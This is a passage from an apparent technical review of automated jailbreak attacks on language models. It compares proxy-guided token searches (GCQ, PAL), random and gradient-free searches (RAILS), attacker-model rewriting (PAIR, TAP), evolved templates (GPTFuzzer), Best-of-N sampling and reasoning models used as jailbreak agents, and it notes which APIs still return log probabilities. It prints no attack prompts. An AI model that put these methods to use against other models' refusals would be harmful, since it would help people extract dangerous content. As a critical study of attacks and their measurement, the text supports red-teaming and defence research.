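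The proxy and the target can have different tokenizers because GCQ gives each candidate to both models as text and uses the proxy only to rank the candidates.

GCG works on one suffix at a time and discards the rest. GCQ keeps a buffer of the best prompts it has found but not yet explored, and always continues from the one with the lowest loss. In an example with invented numbers, the buffer has room for three prompts and holds "oak tin" with a loss of 2.4, "fog sea" at 2.6 and "fog tin" at 3.0. GCQ removes "oak tin", uses the proxy to filter its variations and sends two of them to the target, which give losses of 2.5 and 3.3. The first takes the empty place in the buffer. GCQ discards the second because its loss is higher than any in the buffer. The next step starts from the prompt at 2.5, and if none of its variations has a loss below 2.6, GCQ moves on to "fog sea".

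The buffer also saves queries. A candidate's loss can only grow as the attacker scores more of the target's tokens. If the worst prompt in a full buffer has a loss of 3.0 and the first target token alone adds 3.4 to a new candidate's loss, the attacker can reject the candidate without scoring the remaining tokens. Hayase and colleagues found that stopping early cut the cost of the attack by about 30%.

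### Exact strings from open models

Hayase and colleagues first tested the principle on open models, trying to elicit AdvBench's harmful strings. The search used the proxy model's gradients to choose candidates and the target model's losses to choose among them. It ran for up to 500 steps with a batch of 512, so it could use many more queries than the version they used on OpenAI's model.

With Vicuna-13B as the proxy, the attack made Vicuna-7B produce 38.8% of the strings exactly, whereas GCG prompts replayed from Vicuna-13B produced none. The search could use up to 256,000 queries, while replaying a prompt takes one. Still, the search evidently got information from the target's losses that it could not get from the proxy.

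When Vicuna-7B served as its own proxy, the success rate was 79.1%. Using gradients from another model in the same family therefore halved the success rate, even though the search measured every candidate's exact loss on the target. Gradients from a different model can leave useful swaps off the shortlist, and the search tests only shortlisted swaps on the target.

Neither the largest nor the smallest model was always the best proxy. Vicuna-7B was a poor proxy for the larger Vicuna models, and Vicuna-13B was a poor proxy for Vicuna-7B, but using Vicuna-13B to attack Vicuna-33B reduced effectiveness only slightly. Hayase and colleagues suggest that the two larger models are more like each other than either is like the smallest.

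### An OpenAI model, and the importance of the start

The closed target was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model that continues a text instead of taking turns in a chat. The proxy was the base version of Mistral 7B, which has no refusal training. It would be a poor source for a transfer attack, because a suffix that overcomes refusal can't come from a model that doesn't refuse. As a filter, though, it only has to identify prompts that make the target string more likely.

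Hayase and colleagues allowed 20 tokens for the prompt and $1 for each of the 574 strings. GCQ succeeded on 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each, and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents each. The whole experiment cost $80. These runs had roughly 650 queries per string, or 20 steps, based on the paper's statement that the open-model runs had nearly 400 times as many.

Twenty steps is very few for a search that changes one token at a time, and the attack depended heavily on its starting prompt. Hayase and colleagues filled that prompt with copies of the target string, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This produced 161 of the strings, or 28%, without any search. Of the remaining 413, GCQ solved about 72% within 10 cents and 81% within 20 cents. When they repeated the experiment on 20 strings with random starting tokens, the attack produced only two of them.

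The attack therefore seems to need both the search and a good start. Copies alone succeeded on 28% of strings and the search from random tokens on 10%, but the two together succeeded on 86%. The 10% comes from a small sample and could easily be 25% or 30% in a larger one, but that would still be far below 86%. GPT-5.5's shortcut in *Claudini* relied on similar copying. Judging how good the search is requires separating its effect from that of the start, although an attacker has no reason to do so.

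Target length mattered for the same reason. GCQ succeeded on 97.9% of strings with 20 tokens or fewer and did much worse on longer ones, which don't fit in a 20-token prompt. Hayase and colleagues retried the 39 long strings that had failed, using 40-token prompts and a budget of $2, and all of them succeeded at an average cost of 41 cents. The longer prompt has room for a full copy of the target and also gives the search more tokens to adjust, and the experiment doesn't show which of these explains the improvement.

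These results are strong evidence that an attacker with access to a remote model's scores can make it emit a chosen sentence, but weaker evidence that the attacker can overcome refusal. The target was a completion model, and the attacker controlled the whole prompt, which contained no harmful request to refuse. OpenAI's model also gave slightly different scores each time for the same input, and when Hayase and colleagues ran every solution once more, about 90% produced the target string again.

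### Searching with no proxy and no gradient

An attacker without a suitable proxy can draw swaps at random and choose among them by the target's loss, but each query is then less likely to test a useful swap. Hayase and colleagues compensated for this with a better way to choose which position to change.

GCG spreads its batch over the whole suffix. With 512 candidates and 20 positions, it tests about 26 tokens at each position, even where no swap helps much. The new version first tries a single replacement at every position, which takes 20 queries for a 20-token suffix. It then tests more tokens only at the position where the replacement lowered the loss the most. AutoPrompt picks its position at random. A single trial is a noisy guide to which position is best, but it evidently helps, because the later batch can be much smaller than GCG's without lowering the success rate.

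The test was again to make Vicuna-7B produce exact strings. With gradients, the new version needed about half as many loss queries as the original GCG for the same success rate. With random swaps instead of gradients, it still needed about 30% fewer than the original. Choosing the position well therefore saved more queries than using the gradient, which saved roughly another 20% of the original's total.

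Sitawarin and colleagues reached a similar result with GCG++, their improved white-box version of GCG. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a version of GCG++ that sampled candidates at random succeeded on 78% of requests after 1,000 steps, while the original GCG, with gradients, succeeded on 56%. But this comparison favors random sampling, because GCG++ also had a better target string. Llama-2 strongly prefers to begin a reply with a space, and adding only that space to the target raised ordinary GCG from 56% to 76%. The fairer comparison is with GCG++ using gradients, which succeeded on 94% of requests according to the paper's text and 88% according to one of its tables, so the gradient added 10 to 16 percentage points.

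The gradient therefore helps the search but isn't essential. This is consistent with *Claudini*'s equal-compute ranking, which places gradient-free methods low but assumes the attacker has the weights. An attacker who has only scores can't compute the gradient, and has to decide whether to make the extra queries that a search without it requires.

A proxy isn't always better than random swaps either. Gradients borrowed from Vicuna-13B halved success on Vicuna-7B, whereas the version with no gradient beat ordinary GCG there. The methods differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a plausible explanation is that a misleading gradient can filter out a given swap at every step, while random sampling will eventually try it.

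The same proxy-free search also got past two content-moderation classifiers, one from OpenAI and one open model, on most of the texts tested.

### PAL: from exact strings to compliance

Sitawarin and colleagues developed PAL (proxy-guided attack on LLMs) at about the same time as GCQ, but aimed it at getting models to comply with harmful requests. PAL uses the gradients of a proxy model, Vicuna-7B, to compute GCG's shortlist of token substitutions, and draws 128 candidates from that shortlist. It selects the 32 with the lowest loss on the proxy, then keeps the one with the lowest loss on the target. The search starts from a suffix produced by a complete white-box attack on the proxy, so PAL is in effect a transfer attack refined with queries to the target.

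To save queries, PAL drops a candidate as soon as the target model's most probable next token differs from the one in the target string, provided that another candidate still matches. Suppose the target string is "Roses are red" and two of four candidates make the model begin with "Roses". PAL stops scoring the other two. If only one of the remaining candidates makes the model continue with "are", PAL keeps only that one. This can discard the candidate with the lowest total loss, for example one where "Roses" is narrowly the second most probable first token and the rest of the string is almost certain. Sitawarin and colleagues judged that saving queries mattered much more than avoiding the occasional mistake.

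The limit was 25,000 queries for each of 50 AdvBench requests. RAL, the attack used for comparison in the table, is the same method with random candidates and no proxy. The two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo date from June and November 2023.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAL | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| PAL | 48% | 78% | 70% |
| PAL with a fine-tuned proxy | 42% | 84% | 74% |

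Two of the researchers read the replies themselves and counted only those that would help someone carry out the request, a stricter standard than willingness to answer. But PAL produced a full reply at the end of each step, and a run counted as a success if any of those replies was harmful. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker who keeps checking the output, and using only the final suffix would probably succeed less often.

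Successful runs without fine-tuning took an average of 10,700 queries on Llama-2 and 1,700 and 3,700 on the two versions of GPT-3.5. The medians were lower, at 7,700, 1,100 and 1,600, because a few difficult requests used much of the budget. At January 2024 prices, a success on GPT-3.5 cost an average of 24 or 53 cents, depending on the version, including renting a GPU for the proxy.

The gap between 26% and 48% may not come from the proxy's filtering alone, because PAL also starts from a suffix built on the proxy, while RAL has no proxy to build one on. Sitawarin and colleagues also found that the proxy's loss often rose or levelled off while the target's loss was falling. They suspect that the two losses agree across random candidates but not among the best ones. If so, the proxy can still filter out poor candidates before the target ranks the rest.

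Fine-tuning the proxy on the target's own replies made the two losses fall together. But it changed the number of successful requests by only two or three out of 50, and on Llama-2 the number fell. It also raised the average cost of a success on every model.

The target string guided the search, but a successful response did not have to begin with it. Of the 37 successes on the November version of GPT-3.5 with a fine-tuned proxy, only six began with the exact target opening. Others used slightly different words or went straight to the content.

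### Separating the written prompt from the search

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses an even simpler search. The search randomly changes a few neighbouring tokens of a 25-token suffix and keeps the change if it makes the first token of a compliant reply more likely. It uses no proxy, gradient or batch, so each attempt takes one query. The search is limited to 10,000 attempts per run and ten runs.

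The attack reached a 100% success rate on most of the models tested, but much of that came from a long prompt that the researchers wrote by hand and placed around the request. They also often started the search with a suffix that had worked on an easier request, which they call self-transfer. The table shows the success rate with each part on 50 AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4. R2D2 is an open model whose developers trained it to resist GCG.

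| Model and prompt | Prompt alone | Prompt and search | Prompt, search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| R2D2, standard prompt | 8% | not reported | 12% |
| R2D2, prompt with an example | 90% | 100% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
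| GPT-4o, prompt rewritten for it | 72% | not reported | 100% |

The relative contributions of the written prompt and the token search varied by model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the prompt alone reached 100%, so that result is no evidence about token search. On R2D2, changing the prompt raised success from 8% to 90%, and the search added the last five requests. On the Llama models, the prompt alone never worked, and success depended on the optimised tokens. The paper's body text gives 48% rather than 50% for Llama-2 with prompt and search, a difference of one request.

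The GPT-4o results show how the prompt and the search depend on each other. The standard prompt succeeded on none of the requests, and adding the search hardly helped. A prompt rewritten for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% before any search. One likely reason the search added so little to the standard prompt is that it has no signal to follow until the compliant opening is among the 20 tokens whose scores the API returns, and a good prompt puts it there.

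The table has no column for the search without the written prompt, so it doesn't show how well the search would work alone. Even where the "prompt alone" column shows zero, the prompt may have made compliance much more likely while the model still refused. The search would then have needed a smaller further increase to succeed.

Self-transfer reduced the number of attempts the most. With it, most requests on Llama-3-8B took fewer than 200 attempts, and under a tenth took 4,000, or about 21 minutes on one graphics processor. These counts are far below PAL's, but they exclude the work of writing the prompt and finding the starting suffix, which had already worked elsewhere.

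Noise was more of a problem for random search than for GCQ. Hayase and colleagues scored one prompt 1,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.068 in the loss, while the best and worst prompts in GCQ's buffer usually differed by at least 3. Random search accepts any improvement, however small. If a swap changes the true log probability by 0.01 and the API's scores vary by several times that, the search will often keep bad swaps and reject good ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4 Turbo's scores vary between identical queries and concluded that this weakened the search, though it still mostly succeeded.

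The search couldn't run on Claude models because Anthropic returned no log probabilities. The attack on these models instead reused a suffix that the search had found on GPT-4, inside the same written prompt. The next table shows how much the suffix added to the success rate with one attempt per request.

| Model | Written prompt alone | With the suffix from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% |
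| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% |

The suffix added nothing on Claude 2.0 but was decisive on Haiku and Sonnet. So a search on one closed model found tokens that affected some of another company's models, but not the strongest of that generation. All four models date from 2023 and early 2024.

### A search without a written prompt

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) presents RAILS, a method that uses neither a gradient nor a written prompt. It starts from an arbitrary suffix, tests 1,024 random one-token swaps per step and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

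The fairest test of the search itself compared GCG with a stripped-down RAILS on Llama-2-7B, giving each 20 tokens, 250,000 evaluations and one final prompt per request. RAILS succeeded 42% of the time and GCG 45%, with margins of error of four and five points, so the two were about equal. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the gradient isn't essential, and shows that random search doesn't need a hand-written prompt if it has enough evaluations.

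The full version of RAILS succeeded 80% of the time, but not because it searched better. One change was to the loss:

L(x) = α L_AR(x) + (1 − α) L_TF(x)

L_TF is the ordinary loss averaged over the target tokens. L_AR is computed the same way until the model's own greedy reply departs from the target, and then assigns a fixed penalty of 100 to every later token. If the target is "Roses are red" and the model would begin with "Lilies", the search gains almost nothing from making "red" more likely until it gets "Roses" right. This resembles PAL's rule for dropping candidates. With α at 0.9, adding L_AR raised RAILS's success rate by only about three percentage points, from 77%.

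Nearly all the rest of the gain came from the choice of final prompt. The suffix with the lowest loss isn't always the one that gets a full answer, so RAILS records every suffix it tests. When the search ends, it picks 100 of them, half with the lowest losses and half from different points in the search, and generates a full reply to each. A judge model discards the failures, and up to 20 of the others go into the final attack. Picking from different points helps because the suffixes with the lowest losses tend to be near-copies that fail together. On the model used for the selection, this mixture raised success from about 78% to 86%.

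Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that ensuring a low-loss suffix produces a harmful reply matters more than access to gradients, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. In a direct attack, the target itself generates the 100 trial replies, so RAILS has 100 chances to find a suffix that works before the official test begins. That is why success fell only from 80% to 78% when they allowed one final prompt instead of 20. GCG tests 256,000 suffixes in a run and then submits one. Checking the target's replies to 100 of those suffixes first might improve GCG just as much, but the comparison doesn't include that version.

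With the best settings for each model, RAILS succeeded on 90.2% of requests on Llama-2, 92.7% on Llama-3 and 100% on Vicuna. These percentages are consistent with a test of 41 requests. The same table lists 82.0%, 95.0% and 82.9% for the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which uses a written prompt, but those figures come from other studies. RAILS therefore removed the need for a written prompt with no obvious loss of success, but it used more computation instead. The first success took an average of 173 steps on Llama-2, or about 177,000 evaluations, and 12 steps on Vicuna, or about 12,000. An attacker can run that many evaluations on a downloaded model, but for a well-defended target behind an API, the number is close to what GCG needs, and query-based methods were designed to avoid needing so many.

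RAILS may be more useful for transfer attacks. It uses no gradients, so, unlike GCG, it can combine open models with different tokenizers. Nurlanov and colleagues tested this on three closed models from 2023 and 2024.

| Open models in the search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama-2 and Qwen | 78.0% | 14.6% | 46.3% |
| Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
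| Llama-3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

Using several models clearly helped on GPT-3.5 and Gemini, but the evidence for GPT-4 is weak. Nurlanov and colleagues describe the rise from 12.2% to 22.0% as the effect of adding a model with a different tokenizer, but the last row replaces Llama-2 with Llama-3 instead of adding Llama-3 to the set. The rise also amounts to four more successful requests, and the same replacement lowered success on the other two targets. Each request had up to 20 prompts, so these figures aren't comparable with the single-suffix rates from other transfer studies.

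They also found that suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred best, while 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the source model. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed a different drawback of long suffixes on Gemma-7B. With 60 tokens, the model often produced the affirmative first word and then answered an unrelated request.

### Which models still return scores

All these direct attacks need scores from the target, so a provider can block them by withholding the scores. After OpenAI first restricted access to them in September 2023, GCQ and PAL obtained the loss indirectly, through an API setting whose behaviour the company changed in March 2024. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that this change made both attacks ineffective on OpenAI's models. Hayase and colleagues report that the loss was still obtainable at a higher price. The two claims are compatible, since a large increase in price defeats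 an attack whose main advantage is its low cost.

In December 2023, OpenAI provided another source of scores when it began returning log probabilities for the most likely tokens in its chat models' replies, at first the top five and later the top 20. Random search needs a score only for the first token of the reply, so the March 2024 change didn't stop it.

Other companies' APIs differed in the scores they returned, so an attacker's options depended on the product as well as the company. In the list that Sitawarin and colleagues compiled in early 2024, Anthropic's API, Google's Gemini API and Cohere's chat API returned no scores. Google still returned the top five scores for PaLM-2, an older model, and Cohere's text-generation service returned scores for the entire vocabulary.

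By 2026, OpenAI's newer models generally did not return log probabilities, according to developers on its user forum. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates the change to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and adds that no reasoning model since then has returned them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread from March 2026, a developer quotes the GPT-5 series' error message that reasoning models don't support log probabilities. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 seem to have been exceptions when reasoning was switched off, since the developer who started *GPT-5.1/5.2* in January 2026 was getting log probabilities from both that way. Older models without reasoning were more likely to return them, and a post in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirms that a request for the top 20 worked on GPT-4.1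 nano, a small model from April 2025.

The evidence for Google is narrower. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a reply to Jiri_Podivin says that Gemini didn't support log probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. That doesn't establish whether Google's own interface returned them.

The models behind the best-known results are also being retired. According to a developer's reply to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*, on 26 March 2026 the company shut off the version of GPT-4 Turbo that Andriushchenko and colleagues had attacked, so no one can check their 96% result on the original model any more. None of the score-based attacks described here has a published result on a closed reasoning model.

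Such a model would probably be harder to attack this way even if its provider returned the scores. The probability of a compliant opening depends on the reasoning before it, which can differ each time the model runs, so a swap might look helpful only because the model happened to reason differently on that query. To check, the attacker would have to average over several runs and pay for the reasoning in each one, as well as for the single token that the search needs.

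## Attacks that use only the model's replies

When an API returns only text, most failed attempts produce similar refusals, so the attacker learns little from each one. The attacker could estimate how close a prompt is to working by sending it many times with random sampling and counting the compliant replies. In the earlier example, a better prompt raised the chance of a compliant opening from 0.1% to 2%. Sending the improved prompt 150 times gives a 95% chance of at least one compliant reply, compared with 14% for the original. Testing each of the 512 candidates in a GCG batch 150 times would take 76,800 queries for a single step.

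Methods for text-only access change whole prompts because rewording a request can change the chance of compliance far more than swapping one token, so the attacker needs fewer attempts to see a difference. A reply can also contain more information than a yes or no, because the model may answer in part, explain its refusal or misunderstand the request. A judge, usually another model, scores each reply, and the attack uses this score in place of the loss.

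### A second model that rewrites the request

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which a second language model, called the attacker, rewords the prompt. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and verdict, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The target sees only the latest prompt. If the target in the earlier poetry example refused to recite a poem but offered to discuss one, the attacker could ask for a discussion that quotes the poem in full.

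PAIR runs 30 of these exchanges for up to three rounds each, so it uses at most 90 queries per request. Most successes came in the first or second round, and in very long exchanges the attacker model began to repeat itself. PAIR therefore seems to succeed more by trying many different framings than by learning from refusals.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR with a method called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In every round, the attacker model writes four new versions of each prompt. An evaluator model discards any version that no longer makes the same request, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies from 1 to 10, and the ten prompts with the highest scores go into the next round. With ten rounds and no early discards, this would take up to 340 queries: 4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each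 of the other eight.

The table compares the two methods on targets from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are dated. Chao and colleagues used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, with Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker and Llama Guard as the judge. Mehrotra and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge, and counted only a score of 10 as success. Their query figures are averages over all requests, including failures.

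| Target | PAIR, tested by Chao and colleagues | PAIR, tested by Mehrotra and colleagues | Mean queries | TAP | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
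| PaLM-2 | not tested | 86% | 27.6 | 98% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

Chao and colleagues also got 3% on Claude Instant 1.2 and 0% on Claude 2.1.

TAP usually succeeded more often than PAIR with fewer queries, but it also had a higher query limit. PAIR's limit in that comparison was apparently 60, since it averaged exactly 60.0 queries on Llama-2, where it never succeeded. The difference in limits matters most on Claude 3 Opus, where TAP used twice as many queries as PAIR.

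To see which part of TAP helped, Mehrotra and colleagues removed one part at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the attack up to 40 times per request to compensate. Without the check for off-topic prompts, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. They suggest that off-topic prompts can fill all ten places and push out the on-topic ones.

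The judge matters more here than in a white-box search because its verdicts decide when the attack stops. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often (88%) but wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless replies. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because it wrongly flagged only 7%, although it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. If each of 90 failed replies had an independent 7% chance of being flagged, almost every request would count as a success. The 0% success rate on Claude 2.1 shows that Llama Guard rarely flags plain refusals, so the replies it wrongly flags are probably vaguer ones.

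Using different judges and requests can also change an attack's measured success rate. Chao and colleagues report a 2% success rate for GCG on Llama-2, while Mehrotra and colleagues report 54%, taken from an earlier version of Chao and colleagues' paper.

Prompts that people can read may transfer better than random-looking suffixes. Among prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 20 of 49 from TAP also worked on GPT-4o, compared with none of 50 from GCG. Results for GPT-3.5 are less clear. GCG's prompts worked 57% of the time in Chao and colleagues' test, slightly more often than PAIR's, but only 8% of the time in Mehrotra and colleagues' test of an older version.

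### Evolving a population of prompts

An evolutionary search keeps a pool of prompts, makes altered copies and adds the successful ones to the pool. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) borrowed the idea from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs until one causes a failure. The attack starts with 77 human-written jailbreak templates, each with a gap for the harmful question. ChatGPT rewrites a template, the attacker puts a question in the gap, and the new template joins the pool if the target model complies.

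The search has to choose between templates that have already done well and templates it has hardly tried. One standard rule gives each template a score:

score = r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average success, n is the number of times the search has picked it, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose N is 100 and c is 0.5. A template with an average of 0.30 after 40 picks scores 0.54, while one with an average of 0.20 after 4 picks scores 0.88, so the search tries the second. Yu and colleagues found that the search could still concentrate on the descendants of one early success under this rule, and replaced it with a form of tree search that keeps the pool more varied.

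They trained their own judge on ChatGPT replies they had labelled by hand, counting partial compliance as success. The judge was right on 96% of held-out replies, compared with 92% for GPT-4. Those replies all came from ChatGPT, so the judge may have been less accurate on replies from Llama-2, the main target.

The original templates alone got answers to all 100 test questions from Vicuna-7B and ChatGPT, and to 54 from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Yu and colleagues then ran the search on the other 46 questions, with up to 500 queries for each.

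| Starting templates | Questions answered by Llama-2 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 |
| Those that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 |
| The five best | 46 of 46 | 22 |
| Those that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 |

The average of 22 queries doesn't include the queries used to find the five best templates. Yu and colleagues found them by trying all 77 templates on 100 questions, which took 7,700 queries to Llama-2, or 167 for each of the 46 questions.

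In a second test, the search had 50,000 queries to find templates that worked on many questions. The best template succeeded on 60% of the 100 questions, compared with 20% for the best human-written one, and the best five together covered up to 96%. These figures are probably too high, because the search chose templates by their success on the same questions. Templates from a longer search on three models also transferred to others, with reported success rates of 90% on Claude 2 and 61% on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. PAIR's 0% success rate on Claude 2.1 therefore doesn't show that Claude models resisted every text-only attack. All these results are from 2023.

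*Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2023), by Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, uses a more conventional genetic algorithm. The algorithm scores every candidate in a population, selects parents, combines parts of them into new candidates and randomly changes the results. The attack needs only the target's raw output, although Mehrotra and colleagues list it among white-box attacks.

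AutoDAN (2023) also uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable prompts, but it ranks them by the target's adversarial loss, so an attacker who sees only the target's replies can't run it directly on the target.

### Sampling random variations

Best-of-N needs no attacker model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the characters of a request, for example their order or capitalisation, and sent variations until one got a harmful answer, up to a limit of 10,000. The replies determine when the attack stops but do not affect the next variation.

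The test used 159 requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers read every reply it flagged. They counted an incomplete answer as a success if it contained relevant information. With all 10,000 samples, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models that are now outdated. Sending each request once, unchanged, succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Sonnet and none to Gemini.

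Success grew slowly but steadily with the number of samples. Hughes and colleagues fitted this relation, where ASR is the attack success rate:

−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

With invented values of a = 3 and b = 0.3, the success rate is 5% after one sample, 22% after 10, 47% after 100, 69% after 1,000 and 83% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in samples roughly halves the negative log of the success rate. Using only the first 1,000 samples, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Their predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

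If every request had the same 1% chance of success per sample, the attack would succeed on 63% of requests after 100 samples and on practically all of them after 1,000. In practice, the success rate grows more slowly because requests differ in difficulty, and the attack succeeds on the easy ones early, leaving the hard ones. Hughes and colleagues also found that requests ranked similarly in difficulty across most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

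*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the relation is a clean power law. It also attributes a later finding, that success starts to grow exponentially once N is large enough, to the small datasets that researchers used. A small dataset contains few extremely hard requests, so the last part of its curve can depend on a handful of cases. Forecasts far beyond the measured range are therefore risky, even though the tenfold forecasts worked fairly well.

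The random changes add to the benefit of repeated sampling. With 500 samples, Best-of-N succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as sending the unchanged request 500 times, depending on the model. But it seldom found a prompt that worked reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again with the same sampling settings, the prompts worked between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model.

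Combining Best-of-N's random variation with another jailbreak can save many queries. A series of example dialogues placed before each request succeeded alone on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding these dialogues to Best-of-N reduced the samples needed for 74% success from about 6,000 to 274.

Extra samples are useful only if they can produce different replies. If a target always gives the same reply to the same prompt, sending that prompt 100 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting the number of distinct replies as a share of the number of samples. It also estimates success at smaller budgets from a stored set of M replies, k of which are successes:

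P(at least one success in N draws) = 1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N replies from M. If four of 100 stored replies are successes, ten replies drawn at random include at least one success 35% of the time. An attacker drawing one reply at a time would need 20.2 draws on average to find the first success.

More samples also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated unchanged requests. Its measured success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a model judged the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Hughes and colleagues' manual review guards against this inflation, but it probably made some of their results too low. A run stopped at the first reply the judge flagged, so if the researchers later rejected that reply, the request counted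 as a failure even if it had samples left.

### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and TAP rely on the attacker model to suggest useful changes, but give it an elaborate search procedure. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, replaced most of that procedure with a conversation. They instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak a target and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets, covering 70 harmful requests. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could begin with harmless questions and build up to the request.

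Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5. A score of 5 required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, and a request counted as a success if any reply scored 5. The table shows the share of the 70 requests on which each attacker succeeded against at least one target.

| Attacker | Requests with a top score | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% | 2.19 |
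| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% | 0.55 |

The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairs succeeded. A single conversation was much less likely to succeed. Success also varied widely by target. With all four attackers combined, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61%, o4-mini on 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.9% (two requests).

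To test whether reasoning mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. Only four of the 900 replies it drew from the targets got the top score. They conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate. But DeepSeek-V3's average harm score was 0.89, higher than that of Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, so reasoning ability isn't enough. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent a jailbreak.

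A stronger attacker model mainly reduces the human work. It can plan several turns ahead, respond to the target's objections and change its approach without a collection of templates or a tree search. Hagendorff and colleagues still refined the attackers' instructions in extensive pretesting and included suggested persuasion strategies. The attackers followed most of these strategies and invented little of their own. Briefly telling them to jailbreak the target, without this guidance, didn't seem to work.

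Hagendorff and colleagues also argue that models get better at undermining other models' safety training as they become more capable. Four attackers are too few to establish this trend, and an attacker's success doesn't depend only on general ability. When Chao and colleagues changed PAIR's attacker while keeping Vicuna-13B as the target, the attack succeeded 88% of the time with Mixtral, 78% with Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5, the largest of the three. They suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered with its attacks, and that the open models were easier to keep to the required output format. Training a model specifically to attack can also make up for small size. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one-billion-parameter attackers trained with reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models.

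### Harmful content, but rarely exact words

An attacker who needs one exact string can't rely on a judge that accepts many different answers. The replies show which words match the target string, but not how close the model came to producing the missing ones. AutoDAN had access to scores but succeeded on only one of 574 strings, which suggests that readable prompts may also be a poor way to control exact wording. The tests of PAIR, TAP, GPTFuzzer, Best-of-N and reasoning-model attackers all measured harmful content, so the high success rates are not evidence that these attacks can make a model repeat a chosen sentence.

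## Counting cost and success on the same terms

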